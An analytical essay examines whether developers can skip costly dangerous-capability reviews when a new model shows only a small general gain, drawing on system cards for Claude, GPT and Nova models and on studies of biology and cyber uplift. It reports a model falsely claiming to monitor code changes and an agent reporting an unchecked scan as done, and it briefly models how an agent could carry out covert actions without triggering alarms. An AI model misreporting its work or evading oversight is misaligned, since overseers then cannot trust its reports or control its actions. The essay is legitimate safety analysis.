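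AI developers have started to build short chains of the same kind. Anthropic considered whether Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, could stand in for the few world-leading specialists that a well-funded team would need to develop a new biological or chemical weapon. It concluded that the model could not, finding its abilities in this area broadly comparable to those of Opus 4.8. A month earlier, Anthropic had cleared Opus 4.8 by comparing it with Mythos Preview. Experts had tested Mythos Preview directly, so Sonnet 5 was two comparisons away from any test with people.

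That is far fewer than 95 devices, and Anthropic ran automated biology tests on each model. It also directly compared Sonnet 5's ability to automate AI research with that of Mythos 5, its newest and strongest model, and Sonnet 5 was weaker on every automated test. A developer can keep chains of comparisons short by recording which model was used in the human trials behind each conclusion and comparing every later version with that model.

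### When a stronger model has already passed

Anthropic argues that Opus 4.8 is below the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons because it is no more capable than Mythos Preview, which was also below the threshold. On this argument, there is little reason to repeat the most expensive tests.

This avoids a lot of testing. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview lists expert red-teaming, in which specialists probe a model for dangerous help, and two uplift trials, one on virology protocols and one on a catastrophic biology scenario. For Opus 4.8, the company used only automated tests.

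The argument is valid only if the new model is no stronger in the domain the threshold covers. A lower overall score can't establish that, so Anthropic compared the two models on biology separately. On nine general life-science evaluations, Opus 4.8 scored lower than Mythos Preview on seven, tied on one and scored higher on one. On the tests aimed at weapons risk, it scored lower on most but higher on two.

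One exception was a test of designing DNA fragments that evade the screening used by companies that make DNA to order. The automated grader scored Opus 4.8 as evading the screening for seven of ten pathogens and Mythos Preview as evading it for none. Anthropic doesn't use this test to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and it thinks the grader wrongly penalised a reasonable approach by Mythos Preview. That explanation is plausible, but it doesn't settle which model is better at this skill.

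The other exception involved predicting how well RNA sequences would perform. Opus 4.8 ranked the full set slightly better than Mythos Preview, with a correlation of 0.786 against 0.768. Anthropic reasonably argued that a real project would make only the most promising sequences, so it added a score for the top 5%. On that measure, Opus 4.8 scored −0.029, no better than chance, and Mythos Preview scored 0.214. But a developer that adds a measure in response to an inconvenient result has some freedom to find one that helps its case, so choosing the measure beforehand would be more convincing.

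The argument holds up fairly well for Opus 4.8. Mythos Preview did better on most of the measures that differed, and it also designed better RNA sequences. The gap in cyber skills was very large. For automated AI research, Anthropic relied more heavily on the overall index, on which Opus 4.8 was 2.8 points behind, and carried over its earlier conclusions without a new staff survey. It supported these conclusions with examples from the model's use inside the company, including one in which Opus 4.8 repeatedly claimed to be monitoring code changes when it wasn't.

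### When the new model may not be weaker

Opus 5, released in July 2026, was a harder case. Anthropic used Mythos 5 as the reference and again left out expert red-teaming and uplift trials, on the grounds that Opus 5 did not go beyond Mythos 5. However, Anthropic's capability index couldn't show which model was stronger, because their 95% intervals largely overlapped. Opus 5 scored 162.1 (158.0 to 167.3) and Mythos 5 scored 161.3 (157.3 to 165.4).

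Opus 5 wasn't behind on the biology tests either. It scored 0.59 on a virology exam with images, compared with 0.56 for Mythos 5. It was modestly better at designing RNA sequences and predicting their performance, but when both models could learn from earlier attempts, Mythos 5 was slightly ahead on most measures. Opus 5 matched or beat Mythos 5 under all five conditions at predicting which altered virus shells would assemble correctly.

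Anthropic still ranked Mythos 5 higher because it handled long, open-ended work better. The main evidence was a small experiment in which a model had 24 hours and a $10,000 budget to design 30 proteins that would bind to one muscle-regulating protein and ignore a near-identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs, ranked and checked. An early version of Opus 5 had two runs. In one, it gave up on telling the two proteins apart and delivered 17 unranked designs. In the other, it delivered nothing and was silent for the last eight hours. Anthropic says Opus 5 kept getting stuck checking its own work.

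Three runs are very little evidence for a ranking, particularly as neither Opus 5 run used the final model. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi also objects that a capable user could work around these weaknesses. Someone running a costly experiment would interrupt the model, give it clearer instructions or start again rather than let it sit idle for eight hours, and Opus 5's lower price and higher speed would make this easier. The objection is strong because the threshold concerns what a well-funded team could achieve with the model, rather than what the model does unsupervised. But poor judgement may be hard to fix from outside, and Anthropic reports that even experienced researchers struggle to get the most out of models in scientific work. A trial with skilled users could have helped settle the matter, but Anthropic had ruled one out because it had already concluded that Opus 5 was the weaker model.

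It also matters how far below the threshold the reference model was. Anthropic had described its decision that Mythos 5 was below the threshold as "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A new model can be roughly equal to a reference that is far below the threshold, or even slightly better, and still be safely below it. But if the reference is only just below it, the reviewer needs good evidence that the new model is weaker, and for Opus 5 that evidence was thin.

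Anthropic took a better approach when it assessed automated AI research. It accepted that Opus 5 was comparable to Mythos 5 and asked directly whether Opus 5 met the threshold. It found no sustained doubling in the pace of its own progress that it could attribute to AI, and after extensive use it judged that the model was not close to replacing its researchers. These judgements may be wrong, but they don't depend on which model is stronger.

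### A domain the overall score can hide

GPT-6 Astra is a good test of relying on one overall score, the Intelligence Index published by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* says that Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, performed similarly on that index. A reviewer with only that description might have applied Sol's review to Astra. But on ExploitBench, where Astra had its perfect score, OpenAI reports 78.5% for Sol. OpenAI also found that Astra met the highest cybersecurity threshold in its safety framework.

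The overall gap isn't certain either. Artificial Analysis (2026) puts Astra six points ahead of Sol in its own article, so the description of the two as similar may come from another version of the index. From a six-point lead, a reviewer could at least have inferred that something had changed, but not that the change included cyber skills. To reuse a stronger model's review, a developer therefore needs a reference model for each domain, which may mean one for biology and another for hacking.

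### The stronger model may have had fewer users

Releasing a new model can increase risk even if it is weaker than the earlier model in every domain, because risk also depends on who has access. Suppose a reviewed model is available to 1,000 people, and a new model gives half as much uplift but is available to a million. If the same share of users attempt harm and get help, the expected harm is 500 times greater with the new model. The difference would be even larger if the 1,000 users were vetted. The new model is still below any capability threshold that the old one was below, so a comparison with a stronger model can be correct about the threshold but provide very little information about total risk.

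Anthropic released Opus 4.8 for general use but did not offer Mythos Preview to the public. It also limits direct access to Mythos 5.1, a later model in the same line, to vetted people and organisations. Anthropic found that Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, performed much like Opus 4.8 in the cyber domain because its classifiers detect cyber requests and hand them to Opus 4.8.

Opus 4.8 is therefore the best earlier model to compare with Opus 5 when considering members of the public who want help with hacking. In Anthropic's ExploitBench runs without safeguards, Mythos 5 produced 132 complete exploits in 410 attempts, Opus 5 produced 99 and Opus 4.8 produced 2. Opus 5 produced a quarter fewer than Mythos 5, the strongest model reviewed, but about 50 times as many as Opus 4.8, whose cyber skills the public could already use. Anthropic responded by giving Opus 5 safeguards similar to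 those of Fable 5, although it let all users search source code for vulnerabilities. Public risk depends more on how well those safeguards work than on Opus 5 ranking below Mythos 5.

For Opus 4.8, Anthropic did examine what wider access would add to autonomy risk. It considered whether the model might undermine research at other AI developers or distort decisions inside major governments, two risks that its assessment of Mythos Preview had not covered. It rated its ability to monitor such use as only a weak protection. For these risks, it switched to comparing Opus 4.8 with Opus 4.7, previously its most capable model on general release, and concluded that the improvement was too small to increase the risk significantly.

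Opus 4.7 was a suitable comparison because it had the same sort of access. But it was the immediate predecessor, so the conclusion covers only the change from that model to the new one. If Anthropic reaches the same conclusion for each new Opus model, the risk from general access could grow considerably without any single release appearing to increase it. To detect this, Anthropic should compare each new model with the last widely available model whose risks from general access received a full assessment.

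## What a general gain says about misuse

Suppose a developer has established that its new model scores two points higher on a capability index than the last version its experts reviewed in full. The developer still doesn't know whether the new model would be more useful to someone trying to make a weapon or break into a hospital's network. It can test for that directly, or try to infer it from how general and dangerous abilities have risen together in other models.

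### The same skills serve harmful and harmless work

Breaking into a company's network and maintaining it both require a person to read unfamiliar code, work out why a script failed and keep track of what they have already tried. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes cyber capabilities as inherently dual-use for this reason.

One of OpenAI's tests shows how the skills used in ordinary programming overlap with those used in a cyberattack. GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, had to notice that a server on a simulated network was running a modified program, find a copy of that program, work out how it behaved and write an attack. Apart from writing the attack, this is much the same work a programmer does when tracing an obscure bug in someone else's software. Earlier models succeeded only when testers gave them the memory addresses they needed.

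Small improvements can also compound over a long project. If a project has 20 steps and a person using the model has a 90% chance of completing each step, the whole project succeeds 12% of the time. At 92% per step, it succeeds 19% of the time, an increase of more than half. But if the better model helps with only five of the steps, the chance of success rises to just under 14%. Real attackers can also retry a failed step, so small gains in reliability help them less.

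It is therefore reasonable to expect a general gain to raise misuse risk, other things being equal. The size of the increase depends on how many of the difficult steps the model helps with, which a general index can't measure.

### How closely dangerous knowledge follows general capability

The best-known evidence of a link comes from *Safetywashing* (2024), in which Ren, Basart and colleagues examined which safety benchmarks mostly measure general capability. They took models' scores on 12 general benchmarks and extracted the single dimension along which the models differed most. This dimension accounted for about 71% of the variation among 26 chat models, and they used each model's position on it as its capability score. They then ranked the models by capability and by their results on various safety tests, and checked how well the rankings agreed.

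One of those tests was the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone cause serious harm. Its rank correlation with general capability was 0.88 for biology, 0.81 for chemistry and 0.86 for cybersecurity. The published figures are negative because the team reversed the scoring so that knowing less counted as safer. Ren and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.82 between mathematics scores on the SAT and the ACT, the two American college entrance exams. By that standard, WMDP was close to being another test of general capability.

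More capable models were also slightly easier to jailbreak, meaning to trick into answering requests they should refuse. Capability correlated negatively with resistance to three kinds of jailbreak, with coefficients from −0.28 to −0.43. The correlations are weak and the models are old, but the results don't suggest that general progress alone makes a model harder to misuse.

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) found a trend in the same direction a year later. The laboratory tested 18 models, and the newer ones had gradually lower safety scores for cyber offence, but none of the 18 reached the laboratory's early-warning level for that risk.

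A broad science test can also overstate what a model knows about hazards. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 commercial models on 3,773 multiple-choice questions in biology and chemistry. Only 304 of the questions dealt with hazards, and the rest covered the science a person would need first. On those 304 questions alone, the models ranked nearly the same as on the full test, with a correlation of 0.93, but 11 of the 12 scored lower, and the average fall was 3.8 percentage points.

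The changes ranged from a fall of 7.3 points to a rise of 1.3, so they didn't cancel out when a developer compared two versions, as they would have if every model had lost exactly 3.8 points. The leader also changed from GPT-5.5 to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but this may be due to chance, since the gap was 1.3 points and a score from 304 questions has a standard error of about 2.6. Most of the hazard questions were about chemistry, so the comparison is weaker evidence about biology. Still, two similar models could easily swap places even with a correlation of 0.93.

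### Why a strong correlation says little about a small step

General capability predicts hazardous knowledge very well across a wide range of models, but it is little help in guessing which of two similar models has more of it. In the same way, age predicts children's heights very well between the ages of two and sixteen, but is little help in guessing which of two children born a month apart is taller. Ren and colleagues' models ranged from one with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to some of the strongest open models of early 2024, while a developer deciding whether to reopen a review is comparing models of similar capability.

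A hypothetical example shows how large the difference is. Suppose that, across many models, general scores and hazard scores each have a standard deviation of 10 and correlate at 0.9. A two-point general gain then predicts a hazard gain of

0.9 × (10/10) × 2 = 1.8 points

Individual models deviate from this relationship, because some know more about hazards than their general scores would suggest and others know less. The standard deviation of those deviations is

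10 × √(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 4.4 points

A gain is the difference between two versions' scores, so the deviations of both versions affect it. If the two deviations are independent, their difference has a standard deviation of 4.4 × √2 ≈ 6.2 points. The 95% range for the hazard gain is then 1.8 plus or minus about 12 points, from a loss of about 10 to a gain of about 14.

Independence is too pessimistic for two versions of the same model, which usually share much of their training. If the old version was unusually good at chemistry, the new one probably is too. Suppose the deviations correlate at 0.8. The standard deviation of their difference falls to

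4.4 × √(2 × (1 − 0.8)) ≈ 2.8 points

and the range narrows to 1.8 plus or minus about 5. That is much better, but the developer still can't tell from the general gain whether hazardous knowledge went up or down. With a general gain of 20 points, the prediction would be a hazard gain of 18, and even the wider range would lie entirely above zero.

The two-point general gain is still evidence of a possible hazard gain. Suppose the developer would want to know about any hazard gain of more than five points. If the versions are closely related, the chance of such a gain is about 12% after a two-point general gain and 3.5% after none. If their deviations are independent, the chances are 30% and 21%. In the first case, the small general gain more than triples the chance of a problem, which may justify a quick check. In the second, a version with no general gain needs the check almost as much.

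All of this assumes a straight-line relationship and deviations that follow a bell curve. The correlation of 0.9 is also too high for models with similar general scores. If their scores had a standard deviation of only 2, the same relationship would produce a correlation of about 0.4. A developer with a long enough record of its own versions could estimate the deviations directly, which would be better than using a correlation from other companies' models.

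### GPT-5.3-Codex

GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in February 2026, is the strongest example of a small gain that mattered. It scored only 1.1 points above OpenAI's previous best on the Epoch index, but it was the first launch that the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity. OpenAI uses that level for models that remove existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking by automating either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and use of serious vulnerabilities.

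In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.3-Codex matched its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on professional hacking puzzles and was slightly better on CVE-Bench, which tests attacks on known weaknesses in web applications. It improved much more on simulated networks, where a model has to plan and carry out a complete attack. Irregular, an outside security laboratory, got mixed results in its own tests.

| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
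|---|---|---|
| Web vulnerabilities (OpenAI) | 87% | 90% |
| Simulated networks completed (OpenAI) | 8 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Network attacks (Irregular) | 68% | 86% |
| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities (Irregular) | 75% | 72% |
| Evading detection (Irregular) | 52% | 53% |

The gain is less clear than the change of level suggests. A network counted as completed if the model succeeded once in 16 attempts, so those scores don't show how reliable the model was. GPT-5.2 Thinking, an earlier general model, had already scored 100% on Irregular's network attacks, although Irregular ran at least part of the comparison in a different harness. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in another Irregular test, which required longer, multi-stage attacks.

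According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced GPT-5.3-Codex as the first model to hit "high". In the system card, however, OpenAI reported that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold, but could not rule it out because the model passed all three of the company's warning tests. OpenAI describes passing those tests as necessary but not sufficient for the High level.

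GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short because it wasn't consistent enough, and OpenAI measures consistency with CVE-Bench. If that was the test it failed, the pass mark was between 87% and 90%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so three percentage points is about three of the 102 attempts. A difference that small could be noise, and a new level of safeguards may have depended on it.

This supports the view that a small gain can be important when a model is close to a threshold. But the index didn't identify the threshold, and OpenAI had already written in its November 2025 system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that it expected models to reach the High level "in the near future". That forecast was a better reason to test the next few releases carefully than the 1.1-point gain. Biology didn't follow the same pattern, since GPT-5.3-Codex performed much like its predecessors on the biology tests.

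An even larger jump in hacking skill had come with almost no change in the Epoch index. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* gives OpenAI's scores on hacking puzzles as 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. GPT-5.1, the general model of the same generation as Codex-Max, scored slightly below GPT-5 on the index. Codex-Max was a specialised coding model, and OpenAI had trained it to condense its own history so it could work on one task for much longer, which may explain a good part of the jump. That training would have given a developer a reason to test the model again, even without a general score.

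### Mythos Preview and the British cyber tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks hacking skill separately from general capability. It estimates a time horizon for hacking tasks, as METR does for software tasks, but at an 80% success rate instead of 50%. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. But Mythos Preview was near the existing trend on the Epoch index, so a reviewer looking only at general progress would have seen nothing unusual.

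How far Mythos Preview exceeded the cyber trend is uncertain. It completed all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt, so AISI couldn't measure its limit. AISI also capped how much text each model could process per task, which kept scores comparable over time but understated what the newest models could do.

AISI's results also raise the question of what counts as a new version. One of its exercises, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take human experts about 20 hours. AISI ran it on checkpoints of Mythos Preview, which are copies of the model saved at different points in its training. According to The Decoder, the first checkpoint tested completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer one completed it in 6 of 10. AISI concluded that capability can jump without a new model release.

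That may be true, but 3 and 6 successes out of 10 are too close to establish it. Two equally capable checkpoints would show a gap at least this large more than a third of the time. The newer checkpoint also completed a second exercise, an attack on a simulated industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. No earlier model had completed it. If the older checkpoint also had ten attempts, a gap of 3 to 0 would still arise by chance about a fifth of the time. Both results favor the newer checkpoint, so together they are more persuasive than either alone. They give a developer good reason to run more attempts and to record exactly which checkpoint each test used.

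AISI's networks were small and had no active defenders, and the model started with access to them. Success there shows that a model can plan and carry out a long attack, but not that it could do so against a company whose security staff were watching.

### Amazon's Nova Premier

A model's knowledge can also improve without a visible gain in practical skill. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) compared that model with its predecessor, Nova Pro. Nova Premier did clearly better on questions about cybersecurity, but its success rate on 40 practical hacking challenges was the same as Nova Pro's. On several challenges it described the right method but failed to carry it out.

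Amazon's safeguards partly explain the unchanged success rate. In one challenge, the model correctly outlined an attack, but a content filter stopped it before it could write the code. The success rate is therefore better evidence of what Amazon's product would do for an ordinary user than of what the model could do without filters. If a later version had weaker filters, some of the hidden ability might appear without further training.

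In biology, the same upgrade improved practical scores more than knowledge scores. Nova Premier gained only two points on the biology part of WMDP and three on the chemistry part, but its scores on two tests of finding mistakes in laboratory protocols rose from 34% to 48% and from 10% to 23%. From the knowledge scores alone, Amazon would have overestimated the practical change in hacking and underestimated it in biology. Neither WMDP nor a general index could have replaced the protocol tests.

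### From a test score to a laboratory

Even a practical test measures only what the model can do by itself. Misuse also requires a person who can get useful help from the model and act on it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, studied this step with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned half to use the internet alone and half to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

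For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) did so, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group.

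So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect of AI. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they later combined all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both a slight disadvantage and more than twice the chance of success.

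Other results suggest some benefit. People with AI succeeded more often at growing cells (69% compared with 55%) and did so about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. They had much more trouble assembling DNA, because the models often gave them wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because videos show hand movements that are hard to describe in words.

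Results for work at a computer are very different. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology questions and design problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.6 to 6.9). The groups were small, with 10 people in one part of the study and 47 in the other. But Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports a similar result, in which AI made non-experts almost five times more likely to write a workable protocol for recreating a virus.

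The models in Zhang and colleagues' study were from roughly the same generation as those in the laboratory trial, so the difference in results probably has more to do with the tasks than with the models. AI seems to help a lot with finding and applying knowledge and much less with handling cells and equipment. If novices usually fail because they lack physical skill, a model that knows slightly more biology won't change the outcome much. It would matter more to someone who has the skill but lacks the knowledge.

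In Zhang and colleagues' study, the models alone also often did better than the novices using them, so the novices weren't getting all the help available. An upgrade could therefore increase uplift without adding knowledge, for example if the new model responded to a confused user with the right question. A general benchmark with well-written questions probably wouldn't measure that improvement. But in the laboratory trial, heavier use of AI didn't predict success at growing cells, so more conversation with a model isn't enough by itself.

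No trial of this kind could measure the effect of a two-point gain. Hong and colleagues compared having AI with not having it, a far bigger change than one upgrade, and their result was still uncertain. If an upgrade raised the share of novices who finish from 6.0% to 6.6%, a trial would need about 26,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Claude Opus 4.1 became available to the AI group only four days before the trial ended, so its effect can't be separated from that of the older models.

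The trial is also limited to models from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst-case estimate, because both the models and people's skill in using them are improving. A developer in late 2026 can reasonably treat the trial as a warning that test scores may overstate practical help, but not as proof that its own model gives little help.

### When similar models are already available

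A gain may also matter less if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere. This marginal-risk argument follows from defining uplift as what a model adds to the other tools available. If a new version improves from 60 to 62 on some dangerous skill and anyone can download a model that scores 65, the new version gives attackers no help they couldn't already get. Amazon's threshold for biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons applies this idea by covering help beyond what public tools and research provide.

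Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) relies on this argument. Code World Model is a fairly small model that anyone can download. It is better at programming than other open models of its size and about as good as some larger ones. To decide whether it was safe to release, Meta compared it with three popular open models: Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-Coder and gpt-oss-120b.

Meta found no sign that Code World Model's strength in programming had made it better at hacking than the three models it was compared with. It solved 10 of 40 Cybench challenges, and the others solved between 7 and 11. On a set of 12 private tasks that involved attacking software, it solved one and the others solved one or two. Its results in biology and chemistry were also at or below the level of comparable open models. Meta concluded that the release added no serious risk beyond what already existed.

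That reasoning is sound but incomplete. An attacker who wants help with hacking has no obvious reason to choose the weaker of two free models, and withholding Code World Model would not have made the stronger ones unavailable. Developers who follow this reasoning also avoid spending scarce expert time on a model that only matches what everyone can already use.

But models that perform similarly on the tests can still differ in how useful they are for misuse. Anyone who downloads an open model can train it further, and Meta did not test what its model could do after being deliberately trained for harm. A strong programming model might gain more from such training than its rivals. A small model is also usually cheaper to run, so it could reach people who couldn't have used a larger one.

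Safeguards also affect the comparison. Jin and colleagues tested how well 12 models resisted an automated attacker that pushed harder with every turn of a conversation. The scores ranged from 60 to almost 100 out of 100, and models with similar knowledge scored very differently. (An automated judge assigned the scores and was more lenient than human experts, so they are more useful for ranking models than as absolute measures.) A knowledgeable model that almost always refuses is not a real alternative for an attacker, so if another company then releases a model with the same knowledge and weak safeguards, the marginal risk is large even though the capability is not new.

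A gain can matter less when a less protected model is already as capable. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest score on the hazard-specific questions and a resistance score in the low seventies. If a better-protected model gained two points of chemical knowledge, an attacker would probably still find DeepSeek-V4-Pro easier to use. The developer of the better-protected model could fairly count that in the model's favour, provided it had checked that DeepSeek-V4-Pro was as good at the task in question.

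A more serious objection is that the baseline keeps moving, so small gains can add up across developers as they do across one developer's versions. If five developers in turn each release an open model two points better than the best one available, open models improve by ten points, though each developer can call its own contribution marginal. The strict version of the argument avoids this because it covers only models no better than what already exists. But developers can easily slip from "no better" to "not much better", particularly when test results are too noisy to separate the two. They could guard against this by comparing each release with a baseline from a fixed date as well as with the current one. A baseline of open models also never falls, because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

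The argument that attackers could get the same help elsewhere is weakest for the most capable models, which have no equivalent. When Mythos Preview completed an attack that no earlier model had managed, its developer couldn't point to a free alternative. A two-point gain at that level may give attackers a new ability, while the same gain in a model well behind the leaders may give them nothing they couldn't already get from another model.

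## What a general gain says about autonomous action

A person who misuses a model chooses the goal, reads the answers and can correct mistakes. An agent that works alone for hours has nobody to correct it, so its mistakes accumulate. A gain that is barely visible in single answers can therefore make a large difference to what the agent finishes.

### Small gains over long tasks

Suppose a task has 100 steps, an agent completes each step 99% of the time, and a single failure ruins the task. The agent then finishes the task with probability

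0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

An agent that completes each step of a 100-step task 99% of the time, with independent errors, has a 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% chance of finishing the task. Raising the per-step rate to 99.5% raises that chance to 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 61%, because the agent fails half as often at each step. The longest task it can finish at least half the time doubles, from about 69 steps to 138.

By Epoch AI's rough conversion, that doubling corresponds to about five index points, and a two-point gain corresponds to cutting the failure rate per step from 1% to 0.76%.

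| Steps in the task | Completion at 99% per step | At 99.24% (about two points better) | At 99.5% (about five points better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99.2% | 99.5% |
| 10 | 90% | 93% | 95% |
| 100 | 37% | 47% | 61% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 2.2% | 8.2% |

The calculation assumes that failures are independent and that the agent never recovers from one. Neither is true of real agents.

The benefit of a lower error rate depends on how often the agent recovers from its errors. Suppose an agent makes errors on 1% of steps and repairs four out of five of them. Halving its error rate raises completion of a 100-step task from 82% to 90%, whereas without recovery completion would rise from 37% to 61%. With recovery, the rise from 37% to 61% occurs on a 500-step task instead, because errors take five times as many steps to do the same damage. Improving recovery can help as much as reducing errors. If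 the agent still makes errors on 1% of steps but repairs nine in ten instead of four in five, its completion of the 100-step task also rises from 82% to 90%.

The effect is weaker when errors occur together instead of independently at each step. If an agent fails only when it misunderstands the assignment at the start, which happens 1% of the time, it finishes 99% of tasks regardless of length, and halving the error rate raises that only to 99.5%. Similarly, if one step of a 100-step task needs a skill the agent lacks, greater reliability on the other 99 won't help it finish.

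Anthropic drew on about 5,600 sessions of internal use to collect examples of Opus 4.8 falling short of a competent researcher. In one three-day session, a user asked the model to run a scan and check that the billing figures it produced were correct. The model got past expired credentials, server errors and broken builds, but didn't check the billing figures before reporting that the scan had finished. In another session, it falsely claimed to be monitoring code changes. After the user's second correction, it wrote itself a rule about proper monitoring, then broke the rule several times. These cases show that an agent's errors can be far from independent, but not how often such errors happen, because Anthropic selected them for being failures.

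Recovery is hardest when an agent is doing something its developer would stop, because the agent can rerun a failed build but can't undo an alarm. If each step of a hidden action has a 1% chance of alerting someone, the agent gets through 100 steps unnoticed 37% of the time. If the chance is 0.5%, that rises to 61%. Multiplying the probabilities for each step may therefore be more realistic for covert action than for ordinary work, though alarms at different steps may not be independent.

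### Model 2

In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an unreleased model that it calls Model 2. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* puts it about 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on Anthropic's capability index, with wide error bars. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, equates that gap to only about a month of progress. But on CoBench, a test related to replacing Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%.

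CoBench uses problems that Anthropic encountered in its own work and eventually solved. The score is the share of these problems for which a model can find the root cause. Anthropic left out problems that Mythos Preview already handled reliably. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff entirely would score about 85%, and Model 2 closed just over a third of the gap between Mythos 5's score and that mark. Even a score of 85% would show only that a model can diagnose problems, which is a different skill from choosing a research question worth pursuing.

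CoBench scores are difficult to connect with general capability. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, and its successor, Mythos 5, scored 4.5 points lower, even though Anthropic described Mythos 5 as the most capable model it had ever trained. The choice of problems should also have favored Mythos 5, because Anthropic had removed those that Mythos Preview found easy. The next general gain was fairly small, but the score rose by 12.5 points.

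Some of this may be noise. If CoBench had 100 problems and each model took a separate set, the 95% interval for the difference between Model 2 and Mythos 5 would be about ±14 points. With 500 problems, it would be about ±6, and giving both models the same problems would narrow it further. Specialisation is another possible explanation. thezvi guesses that Anthropic didn't give Model 2 the full range of general skills because it intended the model for internal work. If so, the purpose of the training was a better clue to the model's research ability than the index was, much as it was for the hacking skills of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

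Model 2 also shows that autonomy risk can begin before release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic doesn't plan to release the model. But SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff use it heavily, including to write software and generate training data. The model has not had the full set of tests that Anthropic runs before a release. Anthropic held a shorter review before internal use and at first limited the model to places with better controls, as thezvi describes. A developer that compares only its released versions would miss a model like this.

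### The pace of AI research

Anthropic also estimates that the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" under human supervision rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Meanwhile, the best score on Epoch's index kept rising at its usual pace of about seven points in six months.

Steady progress in ability can produce a sudden rise in the share of work a model leads. By Epoch's conversion, a gain of seven points more than doubles the length of task a model can handle. If researchers hand over a type of project only once the model usually succeeds at it, they may start handing over many types within a few months. But the share also depends on the tools researchers have and how willing they are to delegate. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings, which may overstate how much work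 a model leads. The figures are good evidence that Anthropic's way of working has changed, but much weaker evidence of how much more capable its models have become.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for the speed of AI progress, with two conditions that Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic must see, or expect to see, capabilities improve twice as fast as they did in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to AI research. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more computing power or other inputs, caused the acceleration.

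The size of a single gain can't show whether a developer has crossed this threshold. If 1.5 points is a normal month's progress, the same gain in two weeks would be twice the normal pace.

For most of 2026, Anthropic found that its pace had not doubled. It reported this in its August risk report, although SiliconANGLE notes that the company was less confident than before because its best internal benchmarks were barely keeping up with the models. In September, Anthropic again found no sustained doubling. That month, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, the writer Ramez Naam also read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Flat results on real tasks are a useful check on rising benchmark scores, though one company's results can't establish what is happening at another.

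More recent evidence has weakened Anthropic's finding. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed 11 weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data and staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Its broader estimate of the speed-up was between 1.3 and 3 times, and its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of it, as described by Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

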